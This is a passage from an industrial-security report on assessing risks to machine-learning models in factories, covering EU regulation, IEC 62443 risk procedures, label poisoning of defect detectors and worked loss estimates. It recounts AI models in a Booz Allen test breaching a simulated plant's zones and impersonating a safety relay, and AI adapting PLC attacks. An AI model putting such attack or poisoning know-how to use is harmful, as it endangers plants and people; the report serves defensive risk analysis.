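The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must tell a national response team and ENISA when they learn that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in their product or that a severe incident has occurred. In both cases, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident.

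The manufacturer must also tell affected users, which matters more to a plant that can't see what happens inside its supplier. A corrupted model update would probably count as a severe incident. Although the reporting article doesn't mention poisoned models, its definition of a severe incident includes anything that can harm a product's ability to protect the integrity of important functions. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives the closely related example of an attacker who takes over a manufacturer's channel for releasing security updates. Manufacturers don't have to report a weakness that researchers have merely demonstrated.

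According to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the reporting duties cover products already on the market, but the duties that start in December 2027 apply to older products only once they are substantially modified. Those later duties include assessing risks, designing products securely and providing security updates. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of turnover.

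Woollacott also notes that component makers have to secure their parts before they know where customers will use them. They can deal with generic threats but can only guess at deployment-dependent ones. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small vendor handled this problem for a security monitoring product in which a language model chooses responses to alarms. The vendor assessed its own software but left out the customer's log sources, operating systems and infrastructure. That boundary is reasonable for a vendor, but it excludes attackers who falsify the customer's logs, so the customer has to analyse that threat.

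The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. It requires manufacturers to ensure that connecting another device to a machine, even remotely, can't create a hazard, and to protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* confirms that the starting date is still 20 January 2027.

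The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to the two later dates in the table. These duties include protection against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. A supplier who puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting them.

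The Omnibus also took machinery out of the part of the AI Act where these duties apply directly. The European Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The trade union federation industriAll Europe objects that this weakens protection for workers, and Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that it temporarily leaves machinery makers without equivalent rules for AI. However, under the new timetable the direct duties would not have applied to machinery before August 2028 either, so the gap until then comes from the postponement. Taking machinery out will lengthen the gap only if the Commission misses that deadline.

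Most factory models will probably never be high-risk under either law. For machinery, the rules concern AI used as a safety component, meaning it performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. A model that stops a robot when someone comes near would qualify, but one that checks a door panel for scratches normally would not, even if its failure could bankrupt the supplier.

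### A factory that works alone

If a factory labels its own data, trains its own model and runs it on its own computers, several of these threats disappear. No outside labeller can sabotage the labels, no other participant can shift the parameters, and no intruder at a cloud host can swap the model. One supplier's update also can't make the factory fail together with 39 others.

Risk can still pass between companies by some routes unless the factory closes them separately. Its engineers probably still use open-source software libraries and may start from a pretrained model. A machine on the same line may contain a vendor's model. Customers may still rely on the quality predictions, whoever trained the model. All the generic threats also remain, including poisoning by the factory's own staff.

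Building models in-house also carries risks. Brintrup and colleagues observe that manufacturers typically leave AI either to engineers who learn it as they go or to AI specialists who know little about manufacturing, so an in-house model may contain mistakes that a good supplier would have avoided. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover a model that a factory builds only for itself, because it applies to products made available on the market.

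A factory that trains alone also has only its own data to learn from. In the oilfield simulation, sites that trained alone scored 0.536, while the shared detector scored 0.650 with the trimmed mean, even though two of the ten participants were attacking it. Under the same attack, the shared detector scored only 0.091 with plain averaging.

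## How should the risk analysis be structured?

A factory that trains its own model faces different threats from one that buys a model, but both can use the same procedure to identify them. Many plants already assess cyber risks to their control systems with IEC 62443, a family of international standards for securing industrial automation. Practitioners disagree about whether machine learning requires anything beyond these standards.

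### Does machine learning need its own analysis?

Under IEC 62443, a plant groups assets with common security needs into zones and controls the connections, called conduits, between them. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues that a plant following the standards should have "little risk from embedded AI". The conduits carry only communication the plant has explicitly allowed, so they block AI that tries to contact anything outside its zone. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, agrees that AI doesn't fundamentally change how to manage security. Sean Tufts of Claroty, which sells OT security products, wants extra measures, including access controls for models and checks on third-party models before they enter the plant.

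Reynolds is right about a large share of the threats. Good zoning can stop a cloud service from sending set points, keep outsiders from querying a model, and separate an intruder on the office network from the training archive. But a conduit controls who can communicate, and usually not whether the data are true. A contractor's false label and a vendor's backdoored update both arrive over approved connections. A supplier can also hide a crack by polishing over it, which doesn't involve the network.

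Zones also separate systems less well in practice than in the design. The consultancy Booz Allen had AI models attack a laboratory copy of a factory with the usual layered zones. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the zoning slowed the models, but they often found another route. One supervisory gateway had live, logged-in sessions with 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified, so a single foothold gave access to them all.

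CISA and its partners name risks that firewalls don't address, such as process models that drift and AI that bypasses safety processes. Their list mixes attacks with ordinary failures and doesn't rank them, so operators who copy it still won't know which risks to address first. The agencies want operators to integrate AI into existing security frameworks and don't ask for a separate analysis.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. IEC 62443-3-2, the part of the standards on risk assessment, requires analysts to identify threats. They are free to include poisoning, but an analyst who has never heard of it won't include it.

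*Applied Risk Management for Plant Operators & Asset Owners* (2025), a guide from the German machinery makers' association VDMA, applies IEC 62443-3-2 to an example plant. It lists theft of process data, eavesdropping and stolen credentials as threats to the historian, and rates the impact of a compromised historian as medium for operations and low for finances and safety. Those ratings are sensible for a database that engineers only consult. If a model that chooses furnace temperatures learns from the same database, the list omits an important threat, tampering with the training data, and the ratings may be too low.

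A plant should do one risk analysis that includes the questions about machine learning. Two separate analyses could easily miss an attack that starts with a stolen password and ends with a badly trained model, because each team would see only half of it.

### A procedure in nine steps

The table gives the steps in order, with what a company can reuse when it moves from one plant to the next.

| Step | What the analyst records | What other plants can reuse |
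|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the function and the harm to avoid | What the model is for, and which outcomes matter most | Little |
| 2. Map data, model and decisions onto zones and conduits | Where each one sits and how it gets there | The map of a standard machine, after a check on site |
| 3. Apply the catalogue of generic threats | Each attack, kept or ruled out with a reason | The catalogue, but not the reasons |
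| 4. Record the deployment facts | Each answer, who gave it and when | The questions, but not the answers |
| 5. Add threats found only there | Who could do what, and why | Nothing, except as examples |
| 6. Trace each path to a consequence | Every link between the attacker's first action and the harm | The links inside the model |
| 7. Rate likelihood and impact | A rating and the reasons for it | The scales |
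| 8. Choose treatment | What the plant will do, and what risk remains | The list of possible controls |
| 9. Set the events that reopen the analysis | Triggers, and who watches for them | Most of the list |

A company with ten plants can prepare much of the risk analysis once for all of them. But copying a finished analysis from one plant to another is more dangerous than starting with a blank one, because the copied answers look as if somebody had checked them for the new plant.

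### The function, the harm and the map

Suppose a model recommends an oven temperature for each batch of resin parts, which cure at about 180 °C. An operator approves each recommendation, and a vendor retrains the model monthly in its cloud.

The analyst begins with the harms: parts that look sound but are still soft inside, a scorched batch, a stopped line and a leaked recipe. This keeps the analysis from filling up with attacks that wouldn't matter. VDMA similarly recommends assessing each asset's confidentiality, integrity and availability only where they are relevant. For example, if the resin's manufacturer prints the curing schedule on the tin, the recipe isn't secret and the analyst can cross its leak off the list.

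The next step is to map how data and models move through the system. Readings go from the oven to the historian and then to the vendor's cloud. The trained model comes back to an on-site server, which shows the model's recommendation on the operator's screen, and the approved temperature goes to the PLC. The vendor also needs to know which parts cured properly, which it learns from a spreadsheet of hardness tests that somebody emails each month. This spreadsheet contains the labels, but a network diagram would probably leave it out.

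To keep its guide short, VDMA assesses assets but not conduits, though it notes that the standard requires both. The risk analysis for a plant that uses machine learning should include conduits, because false data and altered models usually arrive through them.

The drawings may also be wrong. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) observes that documentation for long-lived industrial systems is often fragmented, outdated or missing. Its prototype, ASTRAL, uses a language model to reconstruct a plant's architecture from whatever diagrams exist, and 14 experienced security practitioners found it useful and reliable. It could save an analyst days of work. But it relies on images and a description from the user, so it can't find a modem that is missing from both, and someone still has to inspect the plant in person.

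### From threats to consequences

After finishing the map, the analyst checks where each of the eight generic attacks could enter and writes down a reason for ruling any out. The analyst then asks about the deployment, such as who can edit the labels and how often the plant retrains the model. If nobody knows an answer, the analyst assumes the worse case.

Threats specific to one plant are harder to find because no catalogue lists them. VDMA uses structured brainstorming with STRIDE, a checklist of six types of attack such as spoofing and tampering. It warns that STRIDE depends heavily on the analyst's experience, so it combines it with MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Neither is likely to reveal who has a motive, so the analyst also has to talk to the people who run the line, buy the services and know the incentives.

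At the oven, such a conversation might reveal that operators earn a bonus for output and also enter the hardness results. If they record soft parts as hard enough to protect the bonus, the vendor's model learns to associate lower temperatures with acceptable parts. This requires no hacking, and the operators may not know that the spreadsheet is used to train a model.

The analyst then traces the path one link at a time:

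1. Operators record soft parts as hard.
2. The vendor retrains the model on those records.
3. The model recommends 172 °C.
4. An operator approves it, because it is only slightly lower than usual.
5. The parts leave the oven soft.
6. A customer installs them and they crack.

For each link, the analyst asks what would break it and how soon anyone would notice. The path should end at one of the harms from the first step. An analysis that stops at "the model is wrong" is unfinished, but if the path ends somewhere harmless, the analyst can record that and move on.

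### Rating likelihood and impact

IEC 62443-3-2 offers three levels of impact: A (high), B (medium) and C (low). A death would be rated A, an injury that causes lost working time B, and a minor injury C, with similar scales for operations, finances, legal trouble and public confidence. The rating should describe the eventual harm. The €2,000 it might cost to replace the server that runs the oven model is a poor guide to the harm a bad recommendation could cause.

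Likelihood is harder to rate because, according to VDMA, the standard gives little guidance on it beyond a simple scale of how often events occur. The guide therefore uses "attack potential", a method from another standard, ISO/IEC 18045. The analyst gives points for the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the target that an attack requires, and for how hard it is to get an opportunity. More points mean a harder attack. A total of 0 to 9 makes the likelihood very high, 10 to 13 high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

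In one of VDMA's examples, an attacker takes over a PLC with a default password. The table gives VDMA's score for this attack and the score if AI lets a less expert attacker do it within a day.

| Factor | VDMA's rating | Points | With AI help | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month | 4 | Up to a day | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
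| Opportunity | Moderately hard to get | 4 | Moderately hard to get | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | Medium likelihood | 14 | Very high likelihood | 7 |

AI makes no difference to how easily operators could enter false hardness results. They need no expertise, almost no time and only some inside knowledge, so the attack scores about 3 points. It is therefore rated "very high", but the rating means only that the attack would be easy. Attack potential doesn't measure motive, and most operators don't falsify records, so the analyst has to judge motive separately and write down the reasoning.

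### Incidents and the cost of an attack in 2026

Public incidents offer little help in rating attacks on factory models. Help Net Security reports that in the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. The accounts describe flooding, lost pressure and downtime but do not mention manipulated models. In a 2025 IBM survey, 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, but Food Engineering notes that these happened in business systems, not in operational technology (OT).

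This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Plant operators could mistake poisoning for drift, and a company that discovered an attack might not tell anyone.

There is much better evidence that AI has made it easier to break into control systems. In August 2026, the NSA (2026) and four other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens PLCs in the United States, including in critical manufacturing. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* reports that the attackers were mostly exploring and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. ITPro's *'An evolution in threat actor capabilities'* reports that the agencies are mainly concerned that AI greatly reduces the time, effort and expertise needed to write such scripts.

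The Booz Allen test supports this. Its models achieved all eight objectives, and one needed only about 16 minutes to get past the network's outer defences and start acting in the control zone. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could, but a single run did work that would once have taken several specialists days. The models were given only the network's boundaries at the start, yet one recognised a safety-critical relay and worked out how to impersonate the device the relay was trying to contact. Plants that rely on outsiders not understanding their process should therefore expect less protection from that than before.

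In a less dramatic experiment, researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt an attack from one PLC model to another, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. It took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in AI usage, but the researchers had to steer the AI away from several dead ends. Forescout thinks attackers still have easier options for now, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed, so humans would probably need to do a smaller share of the work now.

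These are all attacks on controllers and networks. They matter to a factory's model because an intruder who gets in with little effort can reach the historian, the model file or the sensor data. They aren't evidence that the intruder would attack the model. Somebody who controls a PLC can already spoil a batch, and would need the model mainly to make the damage look like drift. An analyst should therefore raise the likelihood of paths that begin with a network intrusion, and leave the likelihood of those that begin with a labeller or a supplier's worker roughly unchanged.

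### Why exact probabilities mislead

Suppose a plant has used a model for ten years without a known attack. If the chance of an attack is $p$ a year, the chance of $n$ quiet years is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of so long a quiet period is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For ten years, this is about 26% (the approximation works better for larger $n$), so the plant's clean record is consistent with anything from almost no risk to an attack every four years. If a trade association collected 1,000 quiet years from many plants, the upper limit would fall to 0.3%. But that figure would be an average over plants with very different exposure, and years with undetected attacks would be counted as quiet. Data from before AI made intrusions cheaper is also a poor guide to next year's risk.

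Precise figures can hide this uncertainty, as they do in *Automatic Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems* (Bhosale, 2025), a dissertation from TU Wien. Bhosale modelled a small sorting station with a conveyor, sensors and a robot arm, using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each part's chance of failure depends on the parts that affect it. The dissertation gives the risk that sorting would fail as 0.815824 without protective measures and 0.12002 with them, but it describes the results as covering one year in one passage and one hour in another.

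The probabilities of component failures come from measured failure rates, which can be quite reliable because many identical motors wear out. The probabilities of attacks come from CVSS, a widely used system for scoring the severity of software flaws:

$$P = AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The four factors describe how remotely an attacker can exploit the flaw, how complex the attack is, which privileges it needs, and whether a user must take some action. For the easiest kind of flaw, this gives 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.47. These numbers are weights for ranking flaws, not frequencies obtained by counting attacks. The result also doesn't depend on how well known the target is, so the same flaw scores 0.47 at a famous refinery and at a little-known bakery.

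A range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure, and it is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a successful attack would cost €2 million, and the analyst can say only that its chance is between 0.1% and 3% a year. The expected loss is then between €2,000 and €60,000 a year. A control that would prevent nearly all such attacks is worth buying at €1,000 a year but not at €100,000, wherever the true chance lies in that range. At €20,000, the decision depends on the true chance, so it may be worth paying for a better estimate.

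Ordinal ratings such as "low" and "high" need even less data. They rank risks but don't measure how far apart they are, so an analyst shouldn't multiply the ratings or add ten low risks to get a high one. The boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary, since 9 points of attack potential is rated "very high" and 10 is rated "high".

The main advantage of these ratings is that other people can check them if the analyst writes down the reasons. For example, VDMA's guide gives the same five ratings to an attacker who logs in to the mail server with stolen credentials and to one who exploits an unknown flaw in the firewall. Both attacks score 27 points, so both should be "very low", but the guide calls the second one "medium". Readers can spot this mistake because the guide prints the ratings next to the result. They could not have spotted it if the guide had given only a probability, such as 12%.

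### Treatment and reopening

The plant can reduce a risk, avoid it by not using the model, pass some of the cost to an insurer or supplier, or accept it. Bhosale explains that analysts following IEC 62443-3-2 rate each risk first without protective measures and then with them. The difference between the two ratings shows how much each measure reduces the risk, and so how much risk would return if somebody removed it.

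Controls near the end of a path usually stop more attacks. If the oven's PLC rejects any set point below 175 °C, it blocks the low recommendation whether the cause is false hardness results, a corrupted update or a replaced model file. This check doesn't help if somebody falsifies the oven's temperature reading, because the oven would be too cool even though the set point was correct. A hardness test on a sample from every batch would catch both problems, if the person doing the test doesn't earn a bonus for output.

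VDMA advises repeating the analysis periodically or after a change. "A change" is too vague for a model, because retraining is a change and the oven's vendor does it every month. The plant should name the events in advance:

- The model gets data or labels from a new source.
- The plant introduces a product, material or sensor that the model hasn't seen.
- Somebody opens a new connection or gives the model permission to send commands.
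- Somebody removes a check, for example because a customer stops testing deliveries.
- The vendor changes its subcontractors or the model it builds on.
- Staff find an error in the model that they can't explain.
- A public incident or test shows that an attack has become much easier.

The plant should assign each event that could reopen the analysis to someone who will hear about it. Purchasing staff, for example, are likely to know about a new subcontractor months before the security team does. The analyst usually needs to redo only the paths that an event affects. Routine retraining on the same data sources doesn't require redoing the whole analysis, but the plant should still test each new version of the model.

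### Extra questions for an intrusion detector

A detector appears in the analysis twice, once as a target and once as a control that makes other attacks less likely to succeed, which makes double counting easy. Suppose an analyst assumes that a detector catches 80% of attacks on a tank and cuts the estimated risk by the same percentage. If the intruder who attacks the tank can also falsify the detector's data, the actual reduction may be close to zero.

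The analyst should ask:

- Which attacks would go unnoticed if the detector failed, and who else might notice them?
- Could an intruder who reaches the monitored equipment also reach the detector's data?
- Who decided that the training data were normal, and who has been able to change them since?
- Did those data include every product, recipe step and kind of maintenance?
- Which measurements could an intruder change together without causing an alarm?
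- How many false alarms a day does it raise in this plant, and how many can the staff investigate?
- Can an alarm stop or disconnect anything automatically?

The answer to the first question determines the impact rating, which will be higher for a detector that protects a reactor than for one that protects a packing line.

### How the published methods compare

None of the published methods covers all nine steps well. Two older frameworks are now mainly of historical interest. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) rates how well a company has implemented its controls and how much each one protects its assets. It measures protection more than risk because it leaves out the likelihood of an attack. In 2021, Bitton and colleagues ranked attacks with the help of security experts. They also extended a tool that draws attack graphs, which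 map how an intruder could get from one system to the next, to include training data and models. Including these in the graphs is still useful for tracing an intruder's possible paths.

The most complete method for attacks on models is FRAME, which Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, designed for people who know their system but not adversarial machine learning. The system's owner chooses a type of attacker and answers a questionnaire about access, security and possible harm. Software then gives each attack a score from 0 to 10:

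$$S = \min(10 \times L \times I,\ 10)$$

Here $I$ is the impact on the owner's system, and $L$ is the likelihood that the attack succeeds. FRAME calculates $L$ from how feasible the attack is for the chosen attacker and how often similar attacks succeeded in published research. $L$ doesn't include how often anyone attempts the attack.

| Method | Input | Scoring | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443-3-2 | Zones, conduits, threats and vulnerabilities | Impact A to C, with a free choice of likelihood method | Consensus of experts |
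| VDMA guide | An example plant's assets, with a few threats for each | Impact A to C, and five bands of attack potential | Consensus of the association's experts |
| Breier and colleagues | Assets, controls and the quality of each control | Weighted protection scores from 0 to 1 | An invented example with three controls and four assets |
| Bitton and colleagues | Parts of the machine learning system, and the attacker's access and knowledge | Severity ranked by experts, plus attack graphs | Demonstrations of possible uses |
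| Bhosale | Plant model, failure rates, software flaws and expert estimates | Probabilities from a Bayesian network | One sorting station, and the author's own check against a risk management standard |
| FRAME, by Shapira and colleagues | Questionnaire, and success rates from research papers | 0 to 10 for each attack | Six real systems, judged by their developers and three experts |

FRAME has the best evaluation of the six. The experts gave it an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy, and the developers agreed with its rankings. But both groups saw FRAME's answers before judging them, and people who see a plausible ranking tend to agree with it. A stronger test would have asked the experts for their own rankings first. None of the six systems tested was in a factory; they included an email filter, a satellite system and a model that scores product reviews.

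The success rates are also weaker evidence than they seem. A language model extracted them from research papers, and its average accuracy was 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records. Computer vision was the subject of 56% of the papers, so FRAME probably has much better data for an inspection camera than for a vibration sensor. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work.

A company can use FRAME's scores to decide which attack on a plant to deal with first, but not to judge which of two plants is in more danger. FRAME rescales feasibility so that the easiest attack on a system always gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. If every attack on a plant became ten times harder to carry out, the plant's scores would hardly change. The printed formula for impact also gives lower values for worse harm, contrary to the explanation beside it, which could mislead anyone building their own version.

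FRAME is more convincing on risk treatment. For the model that rates product reviews, adversarial training cut the two highest risk scores, both for evasion, from 5.98 and 5.59 to 1.80 and 1.68. Attacks that slow the model down then ranked highest, although their scores hadn't changed. A plant that stopped its analysis after treating the first risk would have missed this change in ranking.

Bhosale's network, by contrast, has no special treatment of attacks on models, but it shows how a fault in one machine can lead to an injury at another, and it includes human error. Its numbers need caution because of their precision and because of one of the printed rules. That rule calculates the chance that a component fails as the effectiveness of the security fix minus the chance of an attack, so a better fix makes failure more likely.

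A manufacturer could reasonably combine these methods. IEC 62443-3-2 provides the overall structure. VDMA's guide makes it practical for a smaller company but excludes the separate safety systems that protect hazardous processes. FRAME's questionnaire and list of attacks fit the third and fourth steps. A diagram like Bhosale's is a good way to trace consequences, even without the probabilities.

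## What does the analysis show for the same model in two factories?

The case in this section is invented, including every probability and price. Factories A and B make steel brackets and inspect them with the same defect detector. A's brackets hold up shelves. A's staff label the training images, retrain the detector once a year, and load-test every bracket before shipping. B's brackets hold brake lines in cars. An outside firm labels B's training images, B retrains the detector every week, and neither B nor the car maker tests the brackets after inspection.

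In both factories, the attacker labels cracked brackets as sound so that the detector learns to pass them. (In the steel experiment, corrupting less than 12% of the labels was enough to cause significant errors.) An analyst who has followed the procedure as far as the rating step can estimate the expected yearly loss from this one path:

$$R = p \times a \times s \times e \times L$$

The first four factors are probabilities, and each assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

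| Factor | Meaning | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Somebody attempts the attack in a given year | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $a$ | They can change enough labels | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| $s$ | The retrained detector passes cracked brackets | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $e$ | The attack gets past all later checks | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| $L$ | Loss if it does | €2 million | €20 million |
| $R$ | Expected yearly loss | €250 | €180,000 |

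B's expected loss is 720 times A's. The attempt and success factors are the same in both factories, so they cancel. The difference comes from access (4 times higher at B), escape from later checks (18 times) and loss (10 times), and 4 × 18 × 10 = 720. A laboratory test of the detector would measure only the success factor $s$, so it would give the same result for both factories.

Access is more likely at B because more people outside the company handle the labels and weekly retraining gives them 52 chances a year instead of one. The extra chances make access less than 52 times as likely, because somebody who can't reach the labels in March probably can't reach them in April.

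A's escape factor of 0.05 mostly represents the chance that the load test is also faulty, or that nobody acts on its results. It isn't the share of cracked brackets that the test misses. A test that missed one cracked bracket in 20 would still catch most of them, and staff would soon ask why the detector had passed so many.

### Which conclusions survive other numbers?

The attempt rate is the least certain input. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that 34% of industrial organisations in a 2026 SANS Institute survey had a cyber incident in the past year, up from 22% the year before. If 5% of organisations faced an attack on their labels, that would be about one in seven of those with an incident, and there is no public evidence of a share close to that. However, a survey of cyber incidents would probably not count an attack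 by a resentful labeller.

The ratio between the two losses doesn't depend on the attempt rate, as long as the rate is the same in both factories. If it were 0.1%, the expected losses would be €5 and €3,600, and B's would still be 720 times as high. Attackers would have to target the shelf brackets 720 times as often as the brake brackets for the two losses to be equal.

The other inputs are uncertain too. Suppose the analyst can give only ranges for access, escape and loss, and leaves the attempt and success rates unchanged.

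| Factor | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Escape | 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Loss | €1 million to €5 million | €5 million to €40 million |
| Expected yearly loss | €25 to €7,500 | €17,500 to €600,000 |

B is worse throughout these ranges, but the ratio could be as low as 2.3 or as high as 24,000, so the figure of 720 is too uncertain to quote. It is also unclear which difference between the factories matters most. In the first table it appears to be B's missing load test, but with other values from these ranges it could be the size of the loss or the access to labels.

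The ranking isn't certain either. If half of the people who might sabotage A's labels had access to them, A's expected loss could be as high as €18,750, slightly above B's lowest figure.

Changes at A can also close much of the gap, even if A keeps the same detector, labellers and retraining schedule.

| Change at A | A's expected yearly loss | How many times higher B's is |
|---|---|---|
| None | €250 | 720 |
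| A starts selling brackets for brakes (loss of €20 million) | €2,500 | 72 |
| A replaces the load test with a second camera model trained on the same labels (escape of 0.9) | €4,500 | 40 |
| Both | €45,000 | 4 |

The second camera would still catch some of the first model's ordinary mistakes, but its own model would learn from the same false labels, so it might be less of an upgrade than the buyer thinks.

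An expected loss also doesn't show how bad the worst year is. B has a 0.9% chance each year of losing €20 million, which is much worse for most companies than a bill of €180,000 every year. Faulty brake brackets can also kill people, which a purely financial calculation leaves out.

### One anomaly detector in two processes

The same approach works for an intrusion detector. Network monitoring and anomaly detection is one of the most common uses of AI in OT security, reported by 31.5% of respondents in the survey sponsored by Nozomi Networks. Suppose two other plants install the same anomaly detector, which checks process data every 30 seconds. One plant makes a single solvent around the clock, while the other mixes coatings and changes recipe four times a day.

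In both plants, the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of its checks during steady running. For 20 minutes after each recipe change, the coatings plant's readings look unusual and the detector flags half of its checks, which adds 20 false alarms per change.

| | Solvent plant | Coatings plant |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | About 3 | About 83 |
| Staff time, at five minutes per alarm | 14 minutes a day | Nearly 7 hours a day |
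| Cost, at €50 an hour | €4,400 a year | €126,000 a year |

The coatings plant could ignore the detector for 20 minutes after each recipe change. This would leave it unprotected for only 5.6% of the day, but an intruder who can see the production schedule would know when to attack. It could instead group the alarms from each recipe change into one, which would leave about seven a day. Staff would then quickly learn to ignore alarms after a recipe change, and an intruder could exploit that too.

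Training the detector on more data helps if the data include every recipe. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (CISA et al., 2026) describes detectors that learn a baseline as highly effective in OT, but only if the learning period covers all operating modes. If the coatings plant makes one product twice a year at random times, a three-month learning period has a 56% chance of missing both runs.

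The alternative in the guide is to specify which behaviour is valid. Engineers could, for example, write a rule that the feed valve and the drain valve must never be open together. This rule holds for every recipe, needs no training data, and isn't vulnerable to the contamination that ruined some of the detectors in the water treatment tests. But rules only catch problems that the engineers anticipated. The solvent plant could reasonably rely mostly on a learned baseline, while the coatings plant would do better to start with rules and add a separate baseline for each of its common recipe steps.

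Stopping is probably easier at the coatings plant, though, because it can often hold a batch between two steps while somebody investigates an alarm. The solvent plant runs a continuous process, which may take hours or days to restart, so it has more reason to prevent alarms from stopping it automatically.

### Standard safeguards

Some safeguards belong in every plant that uses machine learning because they protect against generic threats. CISA's two guides recommend many of them but do not estimate how much each one reduces risk. The best available evidence is usually how often attackers use the route a safeguard blocks.

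*Access control* limits who can read or change the training data, the model and the equipment. The 2026 guide applies zero trust, an approach in which nobody gets access just for being inside the network, and defenders plan as if an intruder were already there. It advises plants to keep the login system for OT separate from the office one. This matters because 31% of incidents in the SANS survey involved stolen credentials that worked in both (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*). The NSA has since issued zero-trust advice for defence sites, including contractors' networks, ExecutiveGov reports.

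The main drawback of access control is that it can lock out somebody who needs to act quickly. CISA therefore calls emergency access non-negotiable and suggests special accounts that expire soon and leave a detailed record. Access control also gives little protection against B's labellers, who need access to do their job, but B can at least stop them from changing old labels or seeing each other's labels.

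*Signed models* carry a digital signature that shows who issued the file and whether anyone has changed it since. Help Net Security reports that in the SANS survey on AI threats, 24% of respondents named removable media such as USB drives as a way in for attackers, up from 15% a year earlier, and 30% named the supply chain, up from 21%. A signature protects a model that travels by either route, as long as the attacker can't sign files. It doesn't protect against false labels in the training data, because the developer will unknowingly sign the poisoned model.

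Signing takes little computing power, but somebody has to guard the keys and renew the certificates. In its advice on network messages, CISA ranks signing above encryption for most OT, partly because an expired certificate doesn't have to stop communication if the messages are still readable. A plant could treat models similarly and keep the line running on the previous model if a new one fails the signature check.

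*Data provenance* is a record of where each training image came from, who labelled it and who has changed it. It makes wrong labels much cheaper to fix, though it doesn't make any label correct by itself. Suppose B sends 2,000 images a week to 20 labellers at €0.50 an image, and finds after a year that one labeller has been labelling cracks as sound. If B has recorded who labelled what, it can redo that person's work for about €2,600 instead of redoing everything for €52,000.

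*Logging* can shorten an attack and help investigators find its cause, but it doesn't prevent one. CISA warns that logs on OT equipment are often minimal and advises plants to send them out of the OT network over a one-way connection, so that an intruder can't use it to get in. Monitoring tools made for OT detected 38% of the incidents in the SANS survey, more than any other method, while human operators noticed 20%. Hinton reports that only 13% of respondents could see everything across IT and OT, and that the most common obstacle to improving this was budget (43%).

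### Safeguards that fit the plant

The standard safeguards mostly reduce access, while the ones in this group act on what happens after an attacker gets in, so their value depends much more on the plant. Published guidance offers little measured evidence of the effect of either group, but an analyst can roughly estimate how much each of these later safeguards would help.

A second inspection would help B most. Suppose B makes 500,000 brackets a year and a load test costs €0.20 per bracket, or €100,000 a year. If the test is as good as A's, B's expected loss from the attack falls from €180,000 to €10,000. The test would pay for itself against this attack alone if the attempt rate were above about 3%.

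The test would also catch cracks that the detector misses when nobody has attacked it. If 1% of brackets are cracked and the detector normally misses 5% of those, B ships 250 cracked brackets a year. For a part that holds a brake line, these routine misses are a better reason for the test than the attack is.

*Plausibility checks* compare the model's output with what the process makes likely. If B makes 10,000 brackets a week and the detector normally rejects 2%, it should reject about 200. If defects occur independently, the standard deviation is

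$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} = 14$$

A fall to 150 rejects would be more than three standard deviations and would deserve an investigation. An attack that hides a quarter of all defects would therefore show up within about a week, but one that hides 5% would look like chance variation. Real reject rates also vary with the steel and the tools, so B would need a wider margin.

A check based on the physics of the process can be more specific. If too much force in the press causes cracks, and the press recorded too much force for an hour, B should hold that hour's brackets even if the detector passed them all. The check takes some engineering time and occasionally delays a good batch. It works only if the attacker can't also change the press's records.

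*Retraining approval* means that somebody must check a retrained model before it goes into use. The 2026 zero-trust guide describes a formal process for changes to OT, with separate reviews of engineering, safety, physical limits of the equipment, operations and maintenance. It also calls for a full backup immediately before and after each change. The guide does not discuss retraining, but a new model can change what a plant does as much as new controller code can.

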